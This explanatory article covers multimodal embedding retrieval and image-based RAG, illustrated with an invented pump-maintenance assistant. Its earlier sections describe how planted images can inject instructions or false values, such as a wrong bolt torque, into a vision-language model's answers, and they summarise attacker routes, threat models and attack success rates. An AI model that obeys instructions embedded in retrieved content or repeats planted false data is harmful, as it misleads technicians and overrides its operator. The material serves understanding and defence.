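# Multimodal embedding search over images and the prompt-injection risk of retrieved pictures

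## Image search, retrieval-augmented generation and prompt injection

Multimodal embedding search lets people find pictures, such as manual pages, charts and photographs, by typing a query in plain language. A neural network converts each picture and the query into lists of numbers of the same length, and the search program returns the pictures whose numbers are closest to the query's. Many systems then pass those pictures to a language model that accepts both images and text, and the model uses them to write an answer. Anyone who can add a picture to the collection may therefore be able to influence the model. The picture could contain a written command that the model may follow or false information that it may repeat.

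The example throughout is an invented maintenance assistant at a water company. The assistant searches a collection of scanned pump manuals, photographs that technicians have taken on site, and data sheets and service bulletins from outside suppliers. A technician types, "What torque do the casing bolts on the P-40 pump need?" The answer, 45 newton metres, is in a table on one page of a scanned manual.

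Ordinary text search may well miss that table. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, note that most systems that answer questions from PDF files either ignore images, charts and tables or run character recognition on them. Visual document retrieval avoids character recognition by searching pictures of whole pages. The paper mentions one such product, Colette, which organisations host themselves to query technical documents.

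### Embeddings, cosine similarity and top-k retrieval

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image or a text so that similar items lie close together. When images and text share one space, and a program can therefore compare a sentence with a photograph directly, researchers speak of a shared embedding space. (The usual way to get one is contrastive training, which pulls matching images and captions together and pushes mismatched ones apart.)

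The most common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings when one draws each as an arrow from the origin. For embeddings u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Here u · v means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and ‖u‖ is the length of the arrow u. Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for a right angle, to 1 for the same direction.

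Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the technician's question has the embedding (3, 4), and the collection holds three items. Every embedding here has magnitude 5, so we divide each dot product by 5 × 5 = 25.

| Item | Embedding | Dot product with (3, 4) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual page with the torque table | (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 |
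| Site photograph of the pump | (5, 0) | 15 | 0.60 |
| Scanned delivery note | (−4, 3) | 0 | 0.00 |

The collection being searched is called the knowledge base. The retriever scores its items against the query, and in top-k retrieval it returns the k items with the highest scores. With k = 2, the retriever returns the torque table and the photograph for the technician's question.

The system retrieves the k highest-ranked pages, however low their similarity scores. The photograph is retrieved with a score of only 0.60 because no other page scores high enough to take second place. In a larger knowledge base with more pages about the P-40, it would not be retrieved. A planted image, meaning one that an attacker has placed where the knowledge base will take it in, also has to outrank other pages. Suppose a supplier sends a bulletin page whose embedding is (5, 12). Its dot product with the question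 is 63 and its length is 13, so its similarity is 63/65, or about 0.97, and it ranks first. With k = 1, it replaces the true page. With k = 2, it replaces the photograph, and the model receives two pages that may disagree.

### From the question to the answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model receives items retrieved for a question before answering it. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* by Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020). They joined a retriever to a text-writing model and gave it Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. One advantage was that an operator could update the system's information by replacing the collection, without retraining. They combined the question with a retrieved passage by concatenating the two, which is also the source of the security problem.

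In the maintenance assistant the writing is done by a vision-language model, a language model that accepts images alongside text. This is the generator. One question passes through the system as follows:

1. Before anyone asks anything, the embedding model converts every scanned page and photograph into an embedding, and the system stores the results.
2. The technician types the question, and the embedding model converts that too.
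3. The retriever compares the question's embedding with the stored ones and picks the top k images.
4. The application assembles the generator's input, or context: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the technician's question, and the k images.
5. The generator converts the images into vectors that it processes together with the words, and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

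In some systems, a model first writes a caption for each image, and the retriever compares the question with the captions instead of the images. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also examine this design in *Vis-Poison*. In the versions they test, the generator still receives the image at the end.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that uses a model's input to make it depart from its instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something designed to override the operator's rules. In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user or operator plants instructions in content that the model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs, where a candidate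 hides a line in their CV ordering the model to approve it.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave an early description of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They observed that people had until then assumed the attacker was the person prompting the model. When an application retrieves documents, however, an attacker can plant instructions where the application is likely to fetch them, without interacting with it directly. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they built around GPT-4. They also pointed out that models accepting images would let attackers hide prompts in pictures, and constructed an example. The security foundation OWASP now lists this risk in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, which describes instructions hidden in images that accompany harmless text.

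A language model can follow instructions contained in a document, a problem David C compares with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the data separately so that the database engine can never interpret the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from everything that came before. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) traces the same gap to the architecture, where trusted instructions and untrusted documents enter one sequence and pass through the same layers.

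Developers label which text in the context comes from the user and which from a retrieved source. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether these labels work. The researchers wrapped identical web text in different labels and trained classifiers to recognise the label from the model's internal activations, so the classifiers could not rely on wording. They then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning were classified as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when everything was labelled as the user's words. Style affected the classification more than the labels did, which partly explains why a model can give a user's authority to a sentence that merely sounds like a user's request.

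Those experiments used text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) extends the difficulty of separating instructions from data to images, video and audio, but a command in a scanned page reaches the generator by a different path from a typed one and may not work as well. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, compare the two paths under one fixed rule, which they call the trust boundary. The system prompt and the user's question set the task. A retrieved source may supply evidence for the answer, but instructions inside it have no authority, whether it arrives as text or as page images. Under that rule, the maintenance assistant should take a torque value from a supplier's bulletin and ignore an instruction in the same bulletin to recommend the supplier's spare parts.

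### Who can plant an image, and what they know

The most obvious person to plant a malicious image is an insider, such as an employee with permission to add files. A supplier does not need that permission if the company routinely scans incoming bulletins. A customer might upload a photograph of a leaking valve through a support form, and if the company keeps uploads in the knowledge base, later searches can retrieve it. If the assistant also indexes manufacturers' websites, anyone whose page the crawler visits could plant an image too.

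*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), a study of text-only systems, lists several of these routes: edits to Wikipedia, malicious websites, fake news posts and company insiders. It cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Greshake and colleagues describe email as another route, because an attacker can send content straight to an assistant that processes incoming messages.

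These people differ in how well they can guess users' queries. A pump supplier has a good idea of what technicians ask about its pumps, while a stranger on the web may have none. Researchers build assumptions about this knowledge into their threat models, often without emphasizing them, so they are worth checking. Shereen and colleagues limit their attacker to a single added image but also provide a set of likely queries, correct answers and page images resembling the real ones. These seem easy for an insider to obtain and harder for an outsider. The attacker in Liang and colleagues' study adds one image per target question and controls no caption or other accompanying text.

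Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the models. A white-box attacker can see their inner workings and calculate which small changes to an image would raise its retrieval score or push the generator towards a chosen answer. A black-box attacker lacks this information and has to experiment on substitute models or rely on an image that is simply plausible. White-box access is possible in practice because many systems run on models that anyone can download. Zou and colleagues give the example of NVIDIA's ChatRTX, whose default retriever is public.

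Papers use "white-box" and "black-box" differently, so two success rates under the same label can describe attackers of quite different strength. Zou and colleagues' white-box attacker has only the retriever's parameters and cannot query the generator, whereas Shereen and colleagues' has full access to both. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, another study of text, Chang, Bao and colleagues let their black-box attacker send inputs to the target's embedding model through its public interface and collect the embeddings. Zou and colleagues' black-box attacker cannot do this, and Liang and colleagues' has no access to any component.

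### The two conditions of a successful attack

Zou and colleagues derived two conditions for a planted text, and Shereen and colleagues carried them over to page images. The retrieval condition requires that the retriever returns the planted image for the target query. The generation condition requires that the generator, once it has the image in its context, produces what the attacker wants. Both have to hold, so the probability of success from end to end is a product:

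P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(attacker's output given retrieved)

If the supplier's bulletin reaches the top k for half of the ways technicians phrase the torque question, and the assistant then gives the supplier's false value in 60% of those cases, the attack succeeds 30% of the time. Lewis and colleagues used the same multiplication in their earlier formula for the probability of a RAG answer. They multiplied the probability of each retrieved passage by the probability of the answer given that passage, then summed the results. A planted passage adds one more term to that sum.

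A demonstration that skips retrieval can badly overstate the danger. Chang and colleagues object that most earlier tests of indirect prompt injection did this, for instance by having the user ask about the latest email when that email was the malicious one. In their own trials on 11 standard text collections, ordinary queries never retrieved malicious text that hadn't been tuned for retrieval.

The two conditions can also conflict. Zou and colleagues point out that a text that merely repeats the target question would be easy to retrieve but might not change the answer. A planted page must likewise look enough like a page about P-40 casing bolts to rank highly and still contain whatever is supposed to change the answer.

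Researchers report results as an attack success rate, which can be the share of trials in which the planted image is retrieved, the share in which the generator produces the output the attacker wants, or the share in which both happen. They often measure the two conditions separately, testing the generator by putting the planted image into its context by hand. Multiplying the two rates gives the end-to-end rate only if the retrieved images are about as persuasive as the rest. The product was close to the measured rate in at least one case. Liang and colleagues' weakest retriever returned the planted image for 66.75% of queries in one large collection, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the attacker's answer for 69.5% of planted images. The product is 46.4%, and the measured minimum end-to-end rate was 46.35%.

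An attacker can try to meet the generation condition with a planted instruction or with false evidence. An image-borne instruction reaches the generator through pixels, as legible text or as an optimised pattern that a person would not recognise as writing. False visual evidence is wrong information with no instruction attached. For example, the supplier's bulletin might print 85 newton metres where the true value is 45. The trust boundary does not protect against this, because the assistant is supposed to take values from retrieved pages. A generator that ignored every planted instruction would still give the technician the value 85, and a filter that searches for instructions would find none on the page.

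## How images and text come to share one embedding space

Before training, an image model and a text model produce unrelated numbers, so the cosine similarity between a photograph of a pump and the word "pump" doesn't measure how well they match. Contrastive training makes their outputs comparable by adjusting both models on a very large number of matched pairs of images and text.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI established this approach on a large scale with CLIP, which they presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 terms and kept at most 20,000 pairs per term.

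### Contrastive training step by step

CLIP has two encoders, one neural network for images and another for text. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The training program draws a batch of N images, each with its own text. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs.
2. The image encoder turns each image into an embedding, and the text encoder does the same for each text. A final layer in each encoder gives both embeddings the same number of entries.
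3. The program computes the cosine similarity between every image and every text in the batch. The results fill a table with N rows and N columns, the similarity matrix. The N matched pairs lie on its diagonal, and the other N² − N cells belong to mismatched pairs. At CLIP's batch size the table has more than a billion cells.
4. A formula, the loss, turns the table into one number. The number falls when matched pairs score higher than the mismatched pairs in the same row and column.
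5. The program adjusts both encoders slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then starts again with a new batch.

If sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between image i and text j, the CLIP loss is

L = −(1/2N) × Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

The first fraction converts one image's scores with all N texts into probabilities that add up to 1 and gives the probability of the right text. The second fraction does the same for one text against all N images. The temperature τ is a positive number that divides every similarity.

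For example, in a batch of two image-caption pairs, a photograph of the P-40 pump has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 with the other.

| Temperature | exp(0.30/τ) | exp(0.10/τ) | Probability of the right caption | Loss for the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 403.4 | 7.4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.11 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The similarities are the same in both cases. At a temperature of 0.05, the right caption gets nearly all the probability, so training has little left to correct. At a temperature of 1, it gets only slightly more than half, so training would keep pushing the two scores apart.

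Temperature therefore sets how much a given difference in similarity counts. Large batches need a low temperature because cosine similarity can't go above 1. At temperature 1, even a perfect encoder that scored the match at 1 and the other 32,767 texts at −1 would give the match a probability of only about 0.0002. A low temperature also concentrates training on the wrong captions most similar to the image. At 0.05, a wrong caption with a similarity of 0.25 carries about 20 times the weight of one at 0.10, compared with 1.16 times at temperature 1. Radford and colleagues learned the temperature during training, starting from 0.07, and stopped it from falling below 0.01 to keep training stable.

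SigLIP, a later model from Google DeepMind, uses a different loss. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, treat each cell of the similarity matrix as its own yes-or-no question about whether this image and this text belong together:

L = −(1/N) × Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ( zᵢⱼ × (t × sᵢⱼ + b) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here zᵢⱼ is 1 for a matched pair and −1 for any other, t does the work of 1/τ, and b is a learned offset. (This form follows the paper's pseudocode. The printed equation gives b the opposite sign, which doesn't fit its starting value of −10.)

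Training starts with t = 10 and b = −10. The matched pair from the example gives 10 × 0.30 − 10 = −7, a match probability of about 0.0009 and a loss of 7.0. The mismatched pair gives −9 and a loss of about 0.0001. SigLIP therefore initially scores almost every pair as a mismatch, which is correct for all but one cell in each row. Without the offset, the many mismatches would dominate the first updates.

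The sigmoid loss treats each cell independently of the rest of its row, so it needs less memory and is easier to spread over many chips. Zhai and colleagues found it clearly better than the CLIP loss for batches under about 16,000 pairs, but the difference shrank as batches grew. They tested batches of up to a million pairs and concluded that about 32,000 is enough.

### Embedding models built from vision-language models

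CLIP and SigLIP use one encoder for images and another for text, and combine information from the two only when comparing their final embeddings. If a technician photographs a corroded bolt and types "what replaces this?", the system produces two embeddings for one question and needs some way to combine them.

Most leading embedding models now start from a vision-language model. A vision encoder converts an image into a sequence of vectors, or visual tokens, which enter the same network as the text tokens. Developers remove the part that predicts the next word and use the network's internal state as the embedding. They then train the network contrastively, mostly on queries paired with the items that answer them. The model still embeds queries and stored items separately, so an operator can embed a whole archive before anyone searches it.

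Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba describe one such family in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker*. It accepts text, images, page images and video, alone or mixed. The embedding is the network's final state at a marker that follows the input, where the network can draw on everything that came before. The version with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) produces 2,048 entries, and the version with 8 billion produces 4,096. Training had three stages:

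- The first was contrastive training on a very large synthetic dataset, for which another model wrote the queries.
- In the second, the team used curated data and better-chosen hard negatives, meaning wrong answers that resemble the right one. For the torque question, a hard negative might be the page with the torque for the P-40's flange bolts.
- The third stage was distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. Here the embedding model learned to match the relevance scores of a slower model that reads query and candidate together.

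Distillation made the smaller model better at page search but worse at classification and question answering, so Li and colleagues merged the model's weights from before and after distillation.

Gemini Embedding 2, Google's commercial model, also accepts audio. Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gemini Embedding 2* that it averages the network's states over all tokens and produces a vector of 3,072 entries. The team first trained it on large, noisy sets of images, text and code, then on a wider mixture that included documents, audio and video, often with hard negatives. Finally, they averaged the weights of several training runs. In a search for MSCOCO photographs by caption, the model ranked the right image first for 62.9% of captions, against 53.1% for Google's previous multimodal model. On ViDoRe V2, a test of page search, it scored 64.9, slightly below Voyage 3.5's multimodal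 model at 65.5 and well above Google's previous model at 28.9.

EmbeddingGemma 2 is a much smaller model that anyone can download. It has 744 million parameters, of which 439 million are needed for text and images (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, *EmbeddingGemma 2*, 2026). It accepts the same four kinds of input as Gemini Embedding 2 and produces embeddings with 768 entries. In its first two stages, one text-only and one multimodal, it was trained mainly to copy embeddings from Gemini Embedding 2. The third stage used contrastive training instead. In a test on an intermediate version, that change raised the benchmark score from 52.3 to 55.5, while a similar amount of extra copying did not raise it.

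All three models also produce embeddings that can be shortened. During training, the loss applies to the first part of each embedding as well as to the whole, so an operator can store only that part. Shortening lowers EmbeddingGemma 2's score on the benchmark described below from 59.0 to 56.2 at 256 entries, and to 45.6 at 128.

### How well current models score

Developers mostly compare these models on MMEB-V2, a collection of 78 tasks. *ReLoop-UME* (2026) lists 36 image tasks, 18 video tasks and 24 visual document tasks. For images and video, the score is the percentage of queries for which the top result is correct. The document tasks use nDCG@5, which gives more credit when relevant pages rank higher in the first five results.

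| Model | Parameters | Overall | Images | Video | Visual documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | 439 million | 59.0 | 57.3 | 50.7 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 2 billion | 73.2 | 75.0 | 61.9 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 8 billion | 77.8 | 80.1 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| WeMM-Embedding | 9 billion | 80.6 | 81.9 | 74.3 | 83.3 |

The last of these comes from Tencent. Zhou, Mei and colleagues (2026) report in *WeMM-Embedding* that it ranked first on the public leaderboard on 24 August 2026. They trained it on several hundred million pairs and then on a curated set about a tenth as large. Tencent already uses the model family for search and recommendations in WeChat. The breakdown by task type comes from a more recent comparison, *See the Answer, Learn to Embed* (2026). Alibaba has since released another competitor, a 9-billion-parameter model that, according to *Ovis-Embedding*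 (2026), leads on MMEB-V2 overall and in four of five task groups.

Differences of about a point mean little here, because developers run many of the tests on their own models and the tasks have changed. The older model VLM2Vec-V2 scores 59.2 overall in Li and colleagues' table, which uses corrected versions of some document tasks, and 58.0 in *See the Answer, Learn to Embed*. Document scores matter most for the maintenance assistant, and on those the 9-billion-parameter model is only about four points ahead of one with 2 billion.

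### The modality gap

Embeddings of images and of text can have the same length, and be directly comparable, without being well mixed. In CLIP they form two clusters. When the researchers behind *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) plotted CLIP's embeddings of a standard set of captioned photographs, the images lay in one region and the captions in another. This separation is the modality gap. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) gives the usual measure, the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding:

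gap = ‖ (1/n) Σᵢ f(image i) − (1/n) Σᵢ g(text i) ‖

where f and g are the image and text encoders.

Training on matched pairs leaves images and their captions so far apart because the CLIP loss depends only on differences between scores in the same row or column. If the similarities in the worked example were 0.80 and 0.60 instead of 0.30 and 0.10, the right caption would still get a probability of 0.982 at a temperature of 0.05. An image only has to be closer to its own caption than to other captions, which is possible even when the two are far apart. The sigmoid loss is no stricter, since a change in b can cancel a constant shift in all the scores. *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that SigLIP still has a gap.

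This explains why the gap can persist, but researchers disagree about where it comes from. The team that first described it, in 2022, attributed it to random initialisation. An untrained network tends to place all its outputs in a narrow cone, so two networks start with two separate cones, and contrastive training keeps them apart. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists later suggestions, including the contrastive loss itself, mismatched pairs, the temperature, too little training, and training data in which image and text carry different information.

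Some findings about the cause of the modality gap conflict. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* proves that, under assumptions it calls realistic, initialisation and the contrastive loss together produce a gap. But *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reports experiments in which neither initialisation nor differences in the data accounted for it. That paper also reviews work in which moving the image and text clusters towards each other at low temperature increased the loss. This suggests that the separated arrangement is a local minimum, which training can't leave through small improvements.

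Closing the gap between image and text embeddings after training doesn't reliably improve accuracy. When researchers shift the average image and text embeddings closer together, accuracy rises and falls without a clear pattern and sometimes ends up lower than before. The gap mostly shrinks as the encoders get larger, but *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* found that accuracy did not track this change.

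The gap matters most for search when a knowledge base holds both text and images. Suppose the water company adds typed service notes to its scanned manuals. A typed question is in the same cluster as the notes, so a vaguely relevant note may outscore the scanned page with the answer. If every item is a page image, all the candidates are across the gap from the question, and the ranking suffers less. Shanbhogue and colleagues mention an earlier model, MM-Embed, whose developers chose hard negatives to counter this preference for text.

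Embedding models built from vision-language models should have a smaller gap, because a single network processes both images and text and has already learned to relate them. Some developers also train directly against separation. Schechter Vera and colleagues penalise high similarity among the queries in a batch and among the targets, with the stated purpose of stopping queries and targets from forming separate clusters. If all the typed queries clustered together, their similarity would raise the loss. Li and colleagues used a similar penalty in their first stage but dropped it in the second because retrieval improved without it. Measurements of the gap in these newer models are hard to find, so it's reasonable to expect a smaller gap but not to assume there is none.

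### Reading words printed in an image

Radford and colleagues found that CLIP had learned some character recognition from captioned images, though nobody had set out to teach it to read. The training data probably explains this. If a photograph shows a crate with "P-40" on the side and the caption also contains "P-40", connecting the two lowers the model's loss. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) makes this argument about captions that repeat the words visible in an image. The paper examines LAION-2B, a public set of 2 billion image-text pairs that its creators filtered using CLIP. A preference for printed words in CLIP could therefore carry over into models trained on the filtered set.

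Newer models are deliberately trained to read text in images, using scanned documents, charts and infographics paired with questions. In DocVQA, an MMEB-V2 task built from such data, the model receives a page image and a question and must pick the right answer from a list of candidate texts. The larger model in *MoEMB* (2026) picks the right answer for 96.0% of the questions, and for 82.5% in a similar task with charts. A model could hardly reach such scores without using the words and numbers in the images.

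Schechter Vera and colleagues' comparison shows how much this ability has improved. On the document-understanding part of another benchmark, EmbeddingGemma 2 scores 67.3, compared with 46.9 for a large SigLIP model and 29.4 for a CLIP model of about the same size as EmbeddingGemma 2. Higher resolution also helps. A small SigLIP model scores 20.9 with images 224 pixels wide, and a version of almost the same size scores 42.6 at 512 pixels. When the limit on visual tokens per image was raised from 70 to 560 in an intermediate version of EmbeddingGemma 2, the document score rose from 51.6 to 67.6, while the score on ordinary image tasks rose by only about four points.

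Visual document retrieval is possible because embedding models pick up words from pixels. The words "P-40", "casing bolts" and "torque" in the scanned torque table, for example, let it match the technician's question. (Some systems keep many embeddings per page and match them to the words of the query, an approach called late interaction.) Adding words to a picture can therefore move its embedding. A technician who holds a card reading "P-40 casing" in front of the camera makes the photograph easier to find, and an attacker can use the same effect to bring a planted image closer to a likely question.

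### What an embedding does not record

One embedding has to summarise a whole page, so small details may have little influence on it. In *Visual Product Search Benchmark*, Govindappa (2026), who works for the image-search company nyris, describes a catalogue of 12,531 screws, bolts, clips and similar fasteners, many of which differ only slightly in shape or size. The task is to match workshop photographs to computer-generated pictures of the exact part. He calls it an open question whether general-purpose embedding models can do this reliably. Two pages whose torque tables differ only in listing 85 or 45 present a similar problem, since they would share their layout, subject and nearly all their words.

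Other information is missing because training doesn't require it. Each dataset that Li and colleagues use has four parts: an instruction that defines relevance, queries, documents, and labels that mark which documents are relevant to which queries. Zhou and colleagues use much the same format. Neither format has a field for who made a document, whether its contents are true, or whether a sentence in it is a command. A forged bulletin about P-40 casing bolts still matches the topic of the torque question, so ranking it highly is the behavior that training rewarded.

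Some steps in the training check whether a text agrees with an image. Zhou and colleagues had a model correct captions that contradicted their pictures, and Li and colleagues included plausible wrong answers so that the embedding model would learn to reject them. A bulletin that prints 85 newton metres agrees with the caption "P-40 casing bolts: 85 newton metres", but nothing in the process compares either of them with the pump.

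Embeddings may still contain traces of authorship or tone. Grouping audio recordings by the similarity of their EmbeddingGemma 2 embeddings hardly separates male from female speakers, but a simple classifier trained on those embeddings tells them apart much better. A developer might likewise be able to train a classifier to detect commands or unfamiliar sources from page embeddings. A retriever that ranks pages by cosine similarity has no such classifier, and treats a supplier's page and the manufacturer's the same way.

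## From a query to a retrieved picture or page

For each scanned page that technicians need to search, the system can store text about the page, one embedding of the page image, or about a thousand embeddings of small areas of the image. The operator's choice affects how well the retriever finds a torque table. It also determines which parts of the system process the page's pixels, and so where anyone could notice something planted in them.

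### Searching captions and extracted text

Most document search converts pages to text first. *ColPali* (2024), which introduced a retriever of the same name, describes the usual steps for a PDF. A parser or optical character recognition (OCR) program extracts the words, a layout model separates paragraphs, tables and figures, and another program groups the text into passages. In the simplest setup the paper tested, the software then discarded figures, images and tables as noise, which would remove the technician's torque table before anyone searched for it.

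Captioning is one way to keep such material searchable. In the maintenance assistant, it would work like this:

1. When a page arrives, a vision-language model writes a description of it, such as "Table of tightening torques for the P-40 pump".
2. A text embedding model converts the caption into a vector, or a keyword index records its words. The system also stores a link to the page image.
3. When the technician asks a question, the retriever compares it with the captions and picks the top k.
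4. The application passes the generator the captions, the linked images or both.

Writing captions is slow. *ColPali* mentions methods that take dozens of seconds per page. At 20 seconds a page, one worker would need about 230 days to caption a million pages.

The captioning model also runs before anyone asks a question, so it can't choose details to suit the query. If the caption gives the table's subject but omits its rows, a search for casing bolts may miss the page, and a generator that receives only the caption can't recover the missing value of 45 newton metres. Passing the image to the generator solves the second problem, and the caption then only has to be good enough for the search to find the page.

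### One vector per page

A shared embedding space lets a text query retrieve a picture without a caption. *VisRAG* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) presents a complete pipeline of this kind, which goes from page image to answer without ever converting the page to text.

On ingestion, a vision-language model processes the page image and produces a sequence of internal states. The system combines them into one vector, v, by a weighted average:

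v = Σᵢ wᵢhᵢ, where wᵢ = i / (1 + 2 + … + S)

Here hᵢ is the i-th state and S is the number of states. With three states, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Later states get more weight because each state can draw only on the input up to its own position, so the last ones reflect most of the page. The model embeds the technician's question in the same way, and the retriever ranks pages by cosine similarity. The generator then receives the top k page images themselves.

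Some generators at the time accepted only one image. For these, Yu and colleagues either joined the retrieved pages side by side or had the model answer once per page and kept the answer with the highest weighted confidence:

confidence(a) = P(a | q, d) × exp(s(q, d)) / Σ exp(s(q, d′))

The first factor measures how readily the model produced answer a to question q from page d. The second turns the page's similarity score s into a share of the total over all retrieved pages d′. In the earlier example, the supplier's bulletin had a similarity of 0.97 and the true torque page 0.96. Their shares are 0.5025 and 0.4975, so the retrieval scores hardly separate them. The false value of 85 would score higher than the true value if the first factor were even slightly larger for the bulletin.

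Generators that accept several images receive all the pages together, so they can at least compare two pages that disagree, which the page-by-page method does not allow.

### Many vectors per page

ColPali keeps separate vectors for different parts of the page. Georgiou (2025) explains in *Spatially-Grounded Document Retrieval via Patch-to-Region Relevance Propagation* that the model scales the page image to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a grid of 32 by 32 patches. On an A4 page, each patch is about 6.6 millimetres wide and 9.3 millimetres high. The model turns each patch and each token of the question into a vector of 128 entries.

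The system encodes pages and questions separately and compares their vectors only at the end, which is why researchers call the method late interaction. It comes from ColBERT, a text retriever of 2020. The score, called MaxSim, is

MaxSim(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

where qᵢ is the vector of the i-th query token and dⱼ the vector of the j-th patch. For each token, the retriever finds the patch with the highest dot product, then adds up these maxima.

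Suppose the query has two tokens, "casing" and "torque", and there are two pages with three patches each. On the correct page, one patch shows the words "casing bolts", another shows the torque column, and the third is blank margin. The other page is a general introduction to pump maintenance, and its patches are all loosely related to both words.

| Page and query token | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Maximum |
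|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torque page, "casing" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Torque page, "torque" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| General page, "casing" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| General page, "torque" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The torque page scores 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, and the general page scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Averaging would reverse the order, because the mean of the six dot products is 0.35 for the torque page and 0.60 for the general page. A retriever would get the same means if it first averaged each page's patch vectors and the query's token vectors, then took the dot product of the two averages. A system that averages before comparing can therefore lose a page whose answer occupies a small area.

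*ColPali* measured this effect by training two retrievers from the same vision-language model on the same data. The one that averaged its vectors into a single embedding scored 58.8 on the paper's page-search benchmark, and the one that used late interaction scored 81.3.

The patch scores also show which parts of a page matched the query. For a question about the hour with the highest electricity generation, ColPali's strongest matches for the word "hour" included the words "hourly" and "hours" on the page and the chart axis showing the hours.

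MaxSim has a less welcome property. A patch that matches nothing in the query adds nothing to the score, but it takes nothing away either. The foot of the supplier's bulletin could therefore contain an unrelated sentence at almost no cost to the page's ranking. (The cost might not be exactly zero, because the model processes the page as a whole and a change in one area can shift the vectors of others.)

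Later retrievers such as ColQwen, ColNomic and Nemotron ColEmbed keep this scoring method but use stronger vision-language models. *Argus-Retriever* (Abdallah, Abdalla et al., 2026) also adjusts a page's vectors to each query, so the same page has different vectors for a table lookup and for a question about a chart. It still processes the image, which is the slow part, only once per page.

### Storing and searching a million pages

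Late interaction needs far more storage. ColPali stores 1,024 patch vectors per page, plus 6 for a short text prompt that accompanies the image. With 128 entries per vector and two bytes per entry, each page takes 263,680 bytes, which matches the 257.5 kilobytes that *ColPali* reports (at 1,024 bytes per kilobyte). The table compares this with the single-vector model that Li and colleagues describe, also at two bytes per entry. The sizes exclude the page images and the search index.

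| Stored for each page | Entries per page | One million pages |
|---|---|---|
| One vector, Qwen3-VL-Embedding 2B | 2,048 | 4.1 GB |
| One vector, Qwen3-VL-Embedding 8B | 4,096 | 8.2 GB |
| 1,030 vectors, ColPali | 131,840 | 264 GB |
| ColPali after merging similar patches, a third as many vectors | about 43,900 | 88 GB |
| ColPali with one bit per entry | 131,840 | 16.5 GB |

Merging patches works because many are nearly identical, such as those that cover white background. Cutting the number of vectors by two-thirds kept 97.8% of ColPali's retrieval performance on average, but performance fell more on the collection with the densest text. The alternative is to store each vector entry as a single bit, which loses precision but keeps every patch.

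*DocPC* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) saves space differently, for searches that should return whole documents. It arranges a document's first four pages in a two-by-two grid and embeds them as one image. This reduced storage by a factor of 10.1, and on the paper's own benchmark it found relevant documents better than a page-by-page index did (nDCG@5 of 44.1 against 38.9). A match on the first four pages would bring in the whole document, including later pages that the retriever never compared with the query.

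Speed is the other difficulty. An exact search compares the query with everything in the knowledge base, which takes about 20 billion dot products for a 20-token query and a million ColPali pages. Approximate nearest-neighbour search examines only a small part of the knowledge base, so it occasionally misses a close match. A common method, HNSW, links each vector to some of its neighbours in a graph with several layers. The search starts in the sparse top layer and keeps moving to a neighbour closer to the query. When no neighbour is closer, it drops to the next layer, which contains more vectors.

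Priya, Jyesta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-Performance Multimodal Discovery*, used HNSW to search 3,612 textbook pages and a small recipe book, which together produced more than 4 million patch vectors. They kept the vectors on disk and used one-bit versions to pick the first candidates.

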